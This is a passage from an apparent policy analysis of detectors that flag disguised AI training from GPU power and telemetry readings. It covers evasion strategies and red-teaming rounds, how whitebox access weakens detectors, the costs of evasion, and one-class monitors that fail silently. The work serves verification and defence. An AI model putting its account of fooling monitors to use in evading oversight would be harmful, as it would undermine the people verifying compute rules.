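Designers can measure the first two rates before anyone uses the detector, but not the third, because any strategy they have an example of is already on the list. The third rate can be measured only when someone tries a new strategy on a finished detector. Kimpson did this with Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers, using three runs of a disguise that was not in their catalogue. The classifier trained only on undisguised work flagged nothing in one of the runs. The other caught all three, but it also mistook all of Kimpson's ordinary prompt reading for training.

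A held-out test is the usual substitute for the third measurement. Rahman and Tajdari use it to represent an opponent whose strategy they have "not yet catalogued". How well it substitutes depends on how much the held-out strategy differs from those in the training data.

Network security programs that look for attacks in internet traffic also have to cope with new ones. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four such programs and set each to raise a false alarm on about 1% of harmless traffic. When Zaro altered known attacks to make them harder to recognise, the programs still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of them, even under the strongest alterations that seemed plausible for a real attacker. Zaro then left whole families of attacks out of the training data, one at a time. On average, the best program caught 76.2% of the omitted family, while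 the worst, which had caught 94.6% of the altered attacks, caught 22.8%.

All four programs reliably caught only one of the six held-out families, floods of traffic from many computers at once, probably because the training data still contained a similar family. When Zaro repeated each test five times with different random samples of training data, the best program caught more than 80% of one held-out family in two repetitions but less than 26% in the other three. Zaro calls testing on held-out families a "controlled proxy" for new attacks, and recommends reporting the results separately from those on altered versions of known attacks.

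Rahman and Tajdari also hold out whole families, grouping variants of the same disguise so that the detector can't learn from one variant and then score well on a near copy. Half of their 20 families have a single variant, and the largest has eleven. However, some of the families are related. The four that spread disguised training over several GPUs are versions of ideas that Rahman and Tajdari had already tried on one GPU, so when they held out one of the four, the detector had still learned from related families.

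### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari built their catalogue in five rounds, acting as both evader and defender. In each round, they designed strategies to target the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained it on recordings of those strategies to produce a *hardened detector*. In some rounds, they also gave the detector new features. The catalogue has six broad classes: changing how busy the GPU is (utilisation manipulation), reducing memory use, imitating other kinds of work, presenting training as inference, spreading training over several GPUs, and exploiting knowledge of the detector's internals.

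The table gives the detection rates in each round. Ranges run from the strategy the detector caught least often to the one it caught most often.

| Round | Main classes of evasion | Before retraining | Hardened, strategy in training data | Hardened, strategy held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilisation manipulation | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Memory reduction, imitation of other work, more utilisation manipulation | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
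| 3 | Training presented as inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations and extensions of earlier classes | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Training spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Evader knows the detector's internals | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

Once the detector was trained on a strategy, it detected that strategy every time. This helps a verifier, because a disguise stops working after someone publishes it or an inspector records it, at least on similar hardware. But the result is close to the minimum one should expect, because Rahman and Tajdari did not limit the depth of their decision trees, and such trees can come close to memorising their training examples.

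The results before retraining varied much more. The detector used in Round 3 had already been trained on two rounds of evasion strategies, and it caught the new ones 48–57% of the time. The original detector, which had not been trained on any evasion strategies, caught them 52–60% of the time, so two rounds of hardening had not helped against the next class of evasion. Earlier hardening did help in Round 4. The original detector caught some single-GPU strategies as little as 19% of the time, whereas the Round 3 detector caught every single-GPU strategy at least 83% of the time. This makes sense because many of the Round 4 strategies extended or combined earlier ones.

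The detector did badly when it was first tested on the Round 3 strategies, but their held-out rates are 87–100%. One reason is that the held-out test trains the detector on every other strategy in the catalogue, including those from Rounds 4 and 5. Another is that Rahman and Tajdari added features in Rounds 3 and 5 in response to the strategies they had just seen, so the held-out strategies had already influenced the detector's design. Both would tend to make the held-out rates higher than the rates on a strategy that was new to both the detector and its designers.

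These detection rates need to be read alongside a false alarm rate, since a detector that flagged everything would score 100% throughout the table. Rahman and Tajdari's detector had a false alarm rate of 3.06% in the test that included disguised training, but made no mistakes in the test on undisguised work alone. It probably became more likely to flag ordinary inference after learning from training workloads that resembled it. If so, each strategy added to the training data may raise the false alarm rate, and a verifier would want to check it again after every round of hardening.

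### The average and the weakest families

Rahman and Tajdari summarise the held-out tests with two averages, which give each family equal weight however many variants it has. For the 18 families in which the evader does not know the detector's internals, the rates add up to 1,713.4, and

1,713.4 ÷ 18 = 95.2%.

The other two families have rates of 87.4% and 42.6%. Including them gives

(1,713.4 + 87.4 + 42.6) ÷ 20 = 92.2%.

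Neither average describes a typical family. The detector caught nine of the 20 families every time, and the median rate is about 99.4%. A few families account for most of the misses, and five have held-out rates below 90%:

- Evader knows the detector's internals: 42.6% and 87.4%
- Utilisation manipulation: 59.1% and 80.4%
- Training presented as inference: 87.3%

The second-worst result, 59.1%, comes from a Round 1 strategy, one of the first that Rahman and Tajdari thought of. It required no inside knowledge of the hardened detector. The six utilisation manipulation families average 88.6%, against 99.9% for the four multi-GPU families.

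That last figure is the most encouraging in the study, because anyone training a model near a legal threshold needs thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it to the traffic between GPUs, which the evader also has to disguise. The original detector's results support this explanation, since it caught 72–100% of multi-GPU evasion without being trained on any disguised examples. But the related families in the training data probably helped too. The largest machine in the tests also had only eight GPUs.

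The worst results are also more informative than the average over families, because a real evader would presumably try to pick a good strategy rather than choose one at random. The worst held-out result is 59.1% when the evader doesn't know the detector's internals and 42.6% when they do.

### How much the evader knows

The figures that apply therefore depend on whether an evader can examine the detector. Rahman and Tajdari treat such access as an extreme case, calling Round 5 a "disaster scenario for governance" comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

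A forum post replying to them, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that the normal assumption should be a "whitebox" evader, the security term for an opponent who can see how a system works. Countries that distrust each other will want to inspect any detector that can accuse them of cheating, so the agreement itself would give the evader a copy.

The post seems right about treaties, since a government is unlikely to accept accusations based on a sealed classifier. A cloud provider, however, can keep its detector private, and its customers have no right to inspect it. The 95.2% average is therefore the more relevant of the two for a provider, although a customer could still learn something about the detector from which jobs the provider asks about.

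For a treaty, even 92.2% is too high, because it averages the two relevant families with 18 in which the evader lacks inside knowledge. The two relevant families average 65%, and that may also be too high. In Round 5, the evader studied the Round 4 detector, but the held-out rates of 42.6% and 87.4% come from a later detector, which Rahman and Tajdari had retrained and given new features. Against the detector the evader had studied, the detection rate fell as low as 6%. If a treaty gave both sides every new version, an evader would always be studying the current one.

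Rahman and Tajdari are more hopeful. They argue that once a detector has learned from a few attacks of this kind, others become much less effective. A rise from 6% to 42.6% is some evidence for this, but it comes from only two families of attacks, each held out while the detector learned from the other. They recommend more rounds in which the evader has inside knowledge, to find out whether detectors become generally more resistant or whether such an evader can always escape detection, and how much performance it would lose by doing so.

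The forum post suggests publishing the algorithm but keeping secret when measurements happen and which chips are measured. That would make it harder for an operator to behave well only when a measurement was due. It would help less against an operator that disguised its workload all the time.

### Disguised recordings from a current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp used their current probe to test a smaller set of four strategies, all intended to make training look like inference. They ran each strategy on the same 17 language models as before and made ten five-second recordings of each combination, for a total of 680 disguised recordings. In each held-out test, they trained the detector on the 930 undisguised recordings and the 510 recordings of three strategies, then tested it on the 170 recordings of the fourth.

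They also ran the opposite test, in which the detector had trained on all four strategies but not on the language model in the recording. Comparing the two tests shows whether the detector has more trouble with a new strategy or a new model.

| Type of training | Learned only from undisguised work | Hardened, strategy held out | Hardened, language model held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
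| Three of the strategies | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| The hardest strategy | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| The hardest strategy, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The ranges here mean something different from those in the Rahman and Tajdari table. They are 95% intervals for the average detection rate, which Gargiulo and Kulp calculated by repeatedly drawing random selections of the 17 models. A range of 48–88% means that the average depended heavily on which models happened to be in the selection. (The row for three strategies combines their separate intervals.)

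For three of the strategies, the detector trained only on undisguised work already caught most of the recordings, and hardening it by training on the other disguises raised this to at least 99%. Hardening also helped against the hardest strategy, but the detector still missed many of those recordings.

The last two columns show that the detector handled new language models better than new evasion strategies. It caught 86–100% of the recordings when it had seen the hardest strategy but not the model, and 48–88% when it had seen the model but not the strategy. A verifier can always record more language models but has no similar way to collect other people's ideas for evasion. The comparison covers only models that fit on one GPU, so the detector might do worse on a much larger model spread over many chips.

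The width of the 48–88% interval is informative in itself. The average lies near the middle, at around 68%, and an interval of 20 points on either side implies that the rates for individual models had a standard deviation of about

20 ÷ 1.96 × √17 ≈ 42 percentage points.

With an average of 68%, the standard deviation can be at most 47 points, which happens when every model's rate is either 0% or 100%. So the detector probably caught nearly all the recordings of some models and hardly any of others.

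A verifier would gain more from watching for longer if misses were independent between recordings. If each five-second recording had an independent 68% chance of raising an alarm, only about 3% of disguised jobs would escape detection in three recordings in a row. But if the misses depend on the model, a job that escapes once will tend to keep escaping, and an hour of recordings may be little better than five seconds.

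### The added rule

Gargiulo and Kulp dealt with the hardest strategy by adding a rule that rechecks any recording the random forest labels as inference. The rule looks for a particular sign of training and can change the label. With it, the held-out rate for this strategy rose from 48–88% to 98–100%. Even the detector trained without disguised recordings reached 90–100% with the rule, so the high rates came mostly from the rule.

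Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after they knew which strategy was getting past the forest, and they applied it only to recordings of that strategy. Although the forest had not been trained on the strategy, the 98% is therefore closer to the first kind of measurement, the detection of a strategy that the designers have already studied, than to the other held-out results. The repair is impressive, and it suggests that the current still contained enough information to identify the training. It doesn't show how well the detector would have done if its designers hadn't known about the fourth strategy in advance.

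Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's cut-off so that it would not relabel any of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings as training, which guarantees no extra false alarms on those recordings. When they set the cut-off using only some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added some false alarms.

### Comparing the two sensors

Kimpson also tested a classifier on held-out evasion strategies, leaving five groups out of its training in turn. The classifier learned from a current probe's recordings of a much smaller language model. It caught every window in four of the groups, and in the fifth it caught 76% of the windows in the weakest run. Kimpson considers this the most favourable case for such a classifier, because it learned from the same GPU that it later monitored, including that GPU's ordinary work.

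In all three studies, a hardened detector caught most held-out strategies nearly every time but had serious trouble with one or a few. Gargiulo and Kulp compare their hardest strategy with the similar one that gave Rahman and Tajdari their lowest rate. The detector using the probe caught 48–88% without the added rule, while the one using built-in readings caught 42.6%. The probe's detector also needed only five seconds of data. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's faster measurements make such evasion substantially harder.

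The comparison doesn't establish that, though it may well be true. Rahman and Tajdari's evader had studied an earlier version of the detector, while Gargiulo and Kulp ran the same four strategies on every model without adapting them to the classifier. The language models and the rest of the training data also differed. Gargiulo and Kulp also give the telemetry study's held-out average as 98.2%, but that is its overall accuracy on all work, disguised or not. The held-out average is 92.2%. A fair comparison would record the same disguised jobs with both sensors at once and give the evader the same knowledge of both detectors.

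## Why success against a list does not settle the matter

In held-out tests, Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught an average of 92.2% of disguised training. It is tempting to read that as the chance of catching the next developer who disguises a training run. The argument against doing so has four steps:

1. A measured detection rate describes the strategies that somebody tested.
2. An evader chooses its own strategy, and doesn't have to take one from the catalogue.
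3. Other things being equal, it will choose whatever the detector catches least often.
4. So the average over the catalogue does not estimate how often the detector would catch a determined evader.

Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose a detector catches nine strategies 99% of the time and a tenth 45% of the time. The average is

(9 × 99 + 45) ÷ 10 = 93.6%.

An evader who picks one of the ten strategies at random has a 93.6% chance of being detected, but one who knows the individual rates picks the tenth, which the detector catches 45% of the time. If a third of evaders know the rates and the rest pick at random, the detector catches 77.4% of all evaders.

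The average also depends on which strategies the designers happened to include. If they add ten more that the detector catches 99% of the time, the average rises to 96.3%, but an informed evader still faces a 45% chance of being caught. Designers can inflate the average this way without meaning to, because variations on a familiar strategy are easier to think of than new ones.

The lowest detection rate in the catalogue is a better guide, but it is only an upper bound. An evader who knows the catalogue can choose the strategy with that rate, and may find an unlisted one that is detected even less often.

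### Held-out tests and complete lists

Held-out tests partly answer the complaint that a measured detection rate describes only the tested strategies, because they test a classifier on a strategy it wasn't trained on. But Kimpson points out that designers can fit a classifier only to the evasions they anticipated. The held-out strategy is also one they anticipated, since the same people thought of it and the others.

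For a rough estimate, we can generously assume that an evader's ideas are no better than the designers', so that every strategy, old or new, is equally likely to be the hardest to detect. With 20 strategies in the catalogue, the chance that one new strategy is harder to detect than all of them is 1 in 21, or about 5%. But an evader can think of many strategies and use only the best. With 20 new ideas, the chance that the evader has the hardest of all 40 to detect is 20/40, or 50%. With 60 new ideas, it is 60/80, or 75%.

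To benefit, the evader needs a way to tell which of its ideas is best, which is one reason access to the detector matters so much. The assumption about equal ideas may also be too favorable to the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari were only two researchers, and their whole dataset came from about 117 GPU-hours of experiments. A government could put far more into the search.

Most researchers in this field are careful not to claim their lists are complete. Gargiulo and Kulp say they did not intend their four strategies as a comprehensive evaluation. Kimpson and colleagues, who tested eight strategies in their simulation of data-centre power, accept that there may be others they didn't consider.

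Seferis and Fist go further and say they compiled a list of "all possible compute structuring methods". Their list has three categories: successive jobs, parallel jobs and disguised jobs. A list of categories can easily be complete if the categories are broad enough, and "disguised as other work" covers every possible disguise. But detection rates can vary widely within a category. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, held-out rates for utilisation manipulation alone ranged from 59% to 100%, so a new strategy's category is a poor guide to whether a detector would catch it.

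Seferis and Fist's better argument doesn't depend on a list. They reason that a disguise can add activity to a training job but can't reduce the compute, speed or communication that the training itself needs. A provider that flags every job above certain cut-offs would therefore flag large training runs in any disguise, including disguises nobody has thought of. This is the right kind of argument for the problem, but the provider would also flag a lot of innocent work, and the cut-offs would have to stay below what serious training requires. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a cut-off that is right today would be nine times too high in two years.

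Even a careful analysis can miss failure cases. Seferis and Fist say that further progress in decentralised training is "the only possible failure case" for their method. They then discuss another, the removal of safety training from models with public weights, which takes little compute. That case lies outside the large training runs they set out to detect, but they also recommend that experts review the method regularly, which would be unnecessary if the list of failure cases were complete.

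### Physical limits

Rahman and Tajdari respond that even an unlisted strategy must obey physics. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and therefore about three times as much energy. They argue that an evader can move this energy use around or do less training, but can't get rid of it.

On a chip that uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 0.21 joules to process a token in inference (2 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^-12) and 0.63 joules in training. A million joules is therefore enough for about 4.8 million tokens of inference or 1.6 million tokens of training.

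A power meter measures the million joules but not the number of tokens the chips processed. The verifier needs that number to use the three-to-one ratio, and for undeclared work only the operator knows it. The ratio limits how much training anyone can get out of a given amount of energy, but it doesn't show what the energy was used for.

The energy per operation isn't fixed either. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules on A100s within a single number format, depending on details that the operator controls and a power meter can't detect. They also asked how much computation an operator could hide behind declared work before the total energy looked too high. In real runs on one chip, they hid up to 41% of what the chip could have done at full speed in that time. Their worst-case calculation gave 116%, which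 is possible because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.

Kimpson and colleagues brought the worst case down to 5.9% with further checks and assumptions, but one of those checks is not yet possible. Even 5.9%, if it applied to every chip in the 29,000-chip example, would leave room for about 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations in 100 days, which is more than the EU's threshold. They measured individual chips, however, and nobody has worked out the equivalent figure for a cluster. They also considered only total energy, and a detector that follows how power changes from moment to moment has more information to use.

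Rahman and Tajdari's results show that disguised training can incur a physical overhead and still escape detection. From the third round onwards, their detector used a measure of cumulative energy. All the disguised training in the fifth round incurred whatever overhead physics requires, yet the detector caught only 42.6% of the hardest family in the held-out test. Hidden training does carry some overhead, so the next question is whether it is large enough to deter anyone.

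### What evasion costs

Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four strategies slowed training by 28.1% to 69.3%. In the data-centre study by Kimpson and colleagues, the two forms of evasion that hid best from their detector didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from each token. To train it equally well, the operator needed 93% more compute with one and 267% more with the other. The table applies these figures to the earlier example of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

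| Measured cost of evasion | Time with 29,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 29,000 |
| 28.1% loss of speed | 139 days | 40,000 |
| 93% more compute | 193 days | 56,000 |
| 69.3% loss of speed | 326 days | 94,000 |
| 267% more compute | 367 days | 106,000 |

These are rough guides, since Gargiulo and Kulp measured speed on one GPU and Kimpson and colleagues measured learning on a model with only 30 million parameters. The effects on speed and learning could be larger or smaller at the scale of the thresholds.

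An evader may not pick the strategy that the detector catches least often. It might accept a somewhat higher risk of detection to finish training sooner, particularly as a slower run gives the verifier more time to notice it. But the evader is still choosing a strategy, so the verifier needs to know the detection rate for the one that best balances speed and risk for the evader, rather than the average rate across strategies.

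Using more compute to evade detection doesn't always hide training better. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the form of evasion that required 267% more compute was easier to detect than the one that required 93% more. Their method flagged every run of the first form within six hours, but only 87% of the 200 runs of the second within a day, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. For 25 of those 200 runs, the test would probably never have raised an alarm, however long it ran.

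Whether a company would choose evasion depends on what the rule demands. Assume a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. The 69 million chip-hours in an honest run to 10^26 operations would then cost about $139 million, and the speed losses that Gargiulo and Kulp measured would add between $54 million and $313 million. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed rental price. Hardly any company would spend that much extra to avoid publishing a transparency report, when California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company that wanted to train a forbidden model would compare the extra cost with the model's value, which could be far higher.

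The delay that evasion causes also matters. Seferis and Fist call a method "effectively safe" if it lengthens training from their assumed limit of 18 months to three years or more. Every training time in the table is under 18 months. Stretching a 100-day run to three years would take a 91% loss of speed, and none of the measured losses is close to that. A shorter delay would still hurt a developer in a competitive market. The slowest run implied by Gargiulo and Kulp's figures takes an extra 226 days. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the compute a rival needed for the same result would fall by roughly half in that time.

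Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the economics of evasion are "unviable at frontier scale". That is plausible for a company whose rivals are training openly at full speed, because a secret programme running at 31% of normal speed would fall behind them. It is much less convincing for a state under an agreed pause, because its rivals have stopped training and even a slowed programme would gain on them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues more generally that the temptation to defect from a treaty depends on how large a lead the defector can build. Slower training limits that lead and so helps deter cheating, but the deterrent is weakest when the other parties are complying most fully.

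### How much detection deters

A detector doesn't have to catch everyone to put people off. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development and can each cheat in secret. In the illustrative case, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts its own programme. If the chance of being found out is p, cheating is no better than complying when

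p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5,

which gives p = 0.32. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough, so even the detector with a 45% worst case might deter this country.

But at a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Gan notes that a government wanting a lower chance of successful cheating would have to pay for more monitoring than deterrence alone requires. The 32% also depends heavily on the payoffs, which Gan chose without evidence. If successful cheating were worth 6 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 70% chance of detection. A government that believed advanced AI would decide the balance of power might value success much more than that. The model also assumes that findings are always correct, but real detectors raise false alarms.

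Verification also gets harder as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later goes faster. In the example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. Compute doubles every six months in the model, and if a secret programme's compute grew at the same rate, that growth alone would make up for a 69.3% loss of speed in about ten months.

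### The cryptomining precedent

People who detect hidden cryptocurrency mining have faced the same problem for longer. Criminals install mining software on other people's computers, and the victims pay for the electricity. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on readings from counters built into a computer's processor. They recorded the mining of 11 cryptocurrencies and 11 other demanding tasks, such as video calls and games, on two laptops. The classifier was almost perfect with samples as short as five seconds.

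Gangwal and colleagues recognised that a miner could try to evade detection, but argued that any evasion would slow the mining and reduce the profit. They therefore assumed that the attacker would not give up any computation, and did not test evasion. In their introduction, however, they describe some miners who already gave up part of their output to avoid being noticed.

The assumption fails because a miner maximises profit by maximising total earnings, not speed. Suppose a miner at full speed lasts one day before somebody removes the software, and one at half speed lasts 30 days. The slower one earns 15 times as much. Rahman and Tajdari cite the mining study as a parallel to the cost of evading their own detector. The parallel is good, but it favours the detector less clearly than they suggest. Six years after the mining study, *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining*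 (2025) still listed deliberate slowing as a drawback of detecting miners by their resource use, and described evasion-resistant detection as needing improvement.

Training is a harder case than mining in two respects. A miner earns something from the first hour, whereas a developer may get little from a training run that an inspector stops early, so the developer has more reason to stay hidden. Gangwal and colleagues could also reasonably hope to list every mining method, because everyone who mines a currency has to use the same published algorithm, and new currencies often reuse existing algorithms. But an AI developer who invents a way to disguise training has no reason to tell anyone.

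### Whether defenders have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari write that "defenders are structurally favored". They rely mainly on the physical resources that training requires and on their results for several GPUs, where the detector caught nearly all the held-out evasion. The detector also learned to catch every strategy once it had examples. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in 2025, writing that verification through chips and external sensors "will likely be circumventable" until research and infrastructure make substantial progress.

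The two views differ less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues were judging whole verification systems, including hardware security, before either of the 2026 detectors existed. They had found plausible workarounds for every problem they identified, and thought states could eventually become confident in the results. Rahman and Tajdari tested one component and assumed the readings were trustworthy. A defender could have the advantage in classifying workloads even if the whole system were still easy to evade.

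Even within classification, "structurally" seems too strong. The defender has an advantage because an evader has to stay hidden for months, and the defender can learn from any strategy it discovers. But the defender usually has to settle on a detector first, and the evader can prepare its response in private. The defender also can't learn from a strategy that succeeds, because nobody reports it. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that defenders did well against most of the strategies tested, especially on several GPUs. For a treaty, Baker and colleagues' caution is the safer starting point until people with no stake in a detector have tried hard to defeat it.

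### Publishing the detector

That raises the question of who should be allowed to see the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari treat the theft of a regulator's classifier as a disaster, but they released their own, which no regulator depends on, and invited others to publish strategies that defeat it. A regulator that keeps its classifier secret gives up this kind of outside testing, but publishing it could help people evade detection.

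Publishing a detector lets other people find its mistakes. Kimpson found that one of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers mislabeled all of his ordinary prompt processing as training, and he could test it only because they had published it. A regulator using a secret classifier might have discovered the same error by making a series of false accusations. But publication also lets operators practice evading the detector, and in the experiments so far, evaders who could practice were detected least often.

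A similar choice arises with data poisoning, where attackers secretly corrupt the data that a model learns from. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that if attackers improve greatly by practising against a company's audits, the company should perhaps restrict who knows the details. It would also make sense to measure how much evaders gain from access to a training detector before deciding how much secrecy is worth. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest the gain is large, though the results come from two families of strategies.

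A cloud provider could reasonably publish its method and error rates while keeping the trained classifier private and replacing it regularly. But it shouldn't count on the classifier staying secret, because departing employees could leak it. The detection rate against an evader with full access to the classifier is therefore worth knowing even while the classifier is private, since it shows how well detection would work after a leak.

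Publishing a successful evasion strategy requires more care than publishing a detector. Once a strategy is public, anyone can use it against every detector that hasn't yet been updated to catch it. Software researchers usually report a security flaw privately and publish it after the vendor has had time to fix it. The same practice would work here if verifiers had someone to receive the reports.

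### What independent red-teaming can add

*Red-teaming* means asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Rahman and Tajdari red-teamed their own detector. An independent team would bring ideas the designers hadn't had, and would have no reason to stop when the results looked good. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies or intelligence agencies could do this work, or that NIST, the US standards agency, could run a contest.

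In such a test, the designers should finish the detector before the red team starts, and the first results should come from that version, before any retraining. The red team should have to produce a useful model, because a disguise that ruins the training is no threat. Forethought's proposed experiments on data poisoning similarly require the red team to train a model that both avoids detection and carries out the attack. The test report should give the lowest and average detection rates, the false alarm rate, the cost of each strategy, and how much time and access the team had.

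If outsiders tried and failed to defeat the detector, that would be evidence in its favour, but not proof. Suppose, as assumed earlier, that all strategies are random draws from the same pool. If outsiders tried 60 new strategies and none was harder to detect than the hardest of the original 20, the chance that the next one would be harder than all those already tried would fall from 1 in 21 to 1 in 81. But an evader that could test 80 strategies of its own on a copy of the detector would still have an even chance of finding one harder to detect than all of those.

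## Checking declared work instead of listing violations

A classifier built to detect training needs examples of training, so its designers have to guess what disguised training will look like. A verifier can avoid some of that guessing by asking the operator what its chips are doing and then checking the answer. Suppose an operator declares that 500 GPUs either run a particular chatbot or sit idle. The verifier then only has to decide whether a signal comes from something other than that chatbot or an idle chip, without working out whether it is training. Cryptocurrency mining, a physics simulation and training disguised in a way nobody has thought of would all break the rules, because the operator declared none of them.

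This also makes hiding harder. As Kimpson points out, hidden work now has to look specifically like the declared work, whereas against a classifier it only has to look unlike training. The verifier needs a complete list of permitted work instead of a complete list of disguises, and an agreement can oblige the operator to supply the first. In exchange, the verifier has to make some new assumptions:

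- The operator has declared all of its legitimate work, and the verifier has genuine recordings of it.
- That work looks much the same from one day to the next.
- Hidden work changes the signal enough for the verifier to notice.
- The declared work really ran, and the rules permit it.

The last assumption covers two problems. Baker and colleagues separate a false declaration from an honest declaration of something forbidden, such as openly reporting the use of a model that lacks a required approval and hoping that nobody notices. Sensors can help with some false declarations, but somebody has to examine the models, data and code directly to catch violations that were honestly declared.

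### A detector that learns only permitted work

A *one-class detector* learns only one kind of work and flags whatever doesn't resemble it. Kimpson built one from the 23.4 hours of GPU current recordings described earlier. It learned from recordings of a small language model writing text, the same model reading prompts, and an idle chip, but none of a model being trained.

The method, an isolation forest, works because unusual values are easy to separate from the rest. Take the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 40. A cut at a random point between 10 and 40 has a 90% chance of isolating the 40, because 27 of the 30 units lie between 13 and 40. It has only a 3% chance of isolating the 10. Kimpson's 500 trees make cuts like this on 25 features of each five-second window. The fewer cuts it takes to isolate a window, the higher its score. The monitor flags windows that score above a threshold, which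 Kimpson set so that 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work would exceed it. It raises an alarm only when it flags three out of five consecutive windows, so a single odd window can't trigger one.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training in five disguised forms. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings in which 188 episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, were mixed into declared work. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

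The false alarm figure is less informative than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. All 188 episodes used the same one of the five disguised forms. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the training started, presumably because of the previous episode, and Kimpson counted these as detected. The margin was also thin, since the alarm level was 0.629 and the hidden training that came closest to passing as declared work scored 0.658 at its lowest.

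The five disguised forms are themselves a list. Kimpson chose them, did not adapt them to the detector, and left out the strategy that had worked best against the two earlier detectors. The detector was not trained on any of the five, so the results amount to five held-out tests and don't provide a detection rate for a sixth form. The one-class method makes it possible to build a detector without a catalogue of evasion strategies, but measuring how well the detector works still requires one.

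The conventional classifier described earlier, which Kimpson trained on the same GPU, did nearly as well, so the one-class detector's main advantage is that the verifier needs to know less in advance.

### Errors in the reference recordings

The method depends on the recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. In one test, Kimpson left the idle chip out of the reference, as an inspector might do by mistake, and the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the detector flagged every window of it. Constant false alarms make such a monitor useless, but the verifier can at least tell that something is wrong.

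A monitor with a corrupt reference can fail without visible signs. If the operator runs training while the verifier is recording the reference, the monitor can later miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on declared work. The same failure can happen without cheating. In another test, the recordings used to set the alarm level included work that was missing from the recordings the detector had learned from. That monitor missed all 188 episodes and showed no sign of a fault.

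A verifier can look for silent failures by running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of windows of undisguised training, and the one that had missed all 188 episodes flagged 0.17%. But one corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training while missing a disguised run completely. Kimpson concludes that the test work must resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work would. The verifier would therefore still need a collection of disguises to check that the monitor works.

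Kimpson also recommends that inspectors watch the recording sessions and spread them over several days. In a rough check, a reference taken from four minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The full reference, covering several days, wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-writing windows on the test day. Nuclear inspectors who compare a warhead's radiation with that of a reference warhead likewise have to establish first that the reference warhead is real.

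The approach probably suits a treaty better than a cloud provider. During an agreed pause, the permitted work at a site might be a few models serving customers, and inspectors could record each one. A cloud provider's tenants run thousands of programs and change them whenever they like, so the reference would never be complete. Even a single AI company serves many models under varying demand, and Kimpson did not test how the effort of recording grows with the number of workloads.

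### Learning the opposite class

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also uses a one-class method, but its reference is language-model training. The detector learned from power readings of one GPU as it trained Llama models. It scored the training of Qwen, another family of language models, as close to that reference. Inference and the training of an image classifier scored further away, and BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary.

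This detector checks whether a chip's activity looks like language-model training. That could be useful for verifying an operator's claim that a chip was busy with a declared training run. It is much less useful for finding hidden training, because it classifies anything unfamiliar as something other than training.

| Detector | Learns from | What it does with unfamiliar work |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | Labelled training, inference and other work | Puts it in whichever group it resembles most |
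| Kimpson's one-class detector | Declared work only | Raises an alarm |
| The ICML study's one-class detector | Language-model training only | Treats it as something other than training |

### Repeating a sample of the work

Even a perfect match shows only that the chip's electrical activity resembles the declared work. In their study of how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter, Kimpson and colleagues had to assume that the declared computation had really run, because a meter can't confirm it. To confirm it, somebody can repeat part of the computation:

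1. The operator commits to its records. It calculates a *hash* of each one, which is a short string that a standard formula derives from a file, and sends the hashes to the verifier. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same one. The operator can therefore keep the file private but can't alter it later without being caught.
2. After receiving the hashes, the verifier picks some records at random.
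3. The operator supplies those records to a protected facility, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the work and compares the results.

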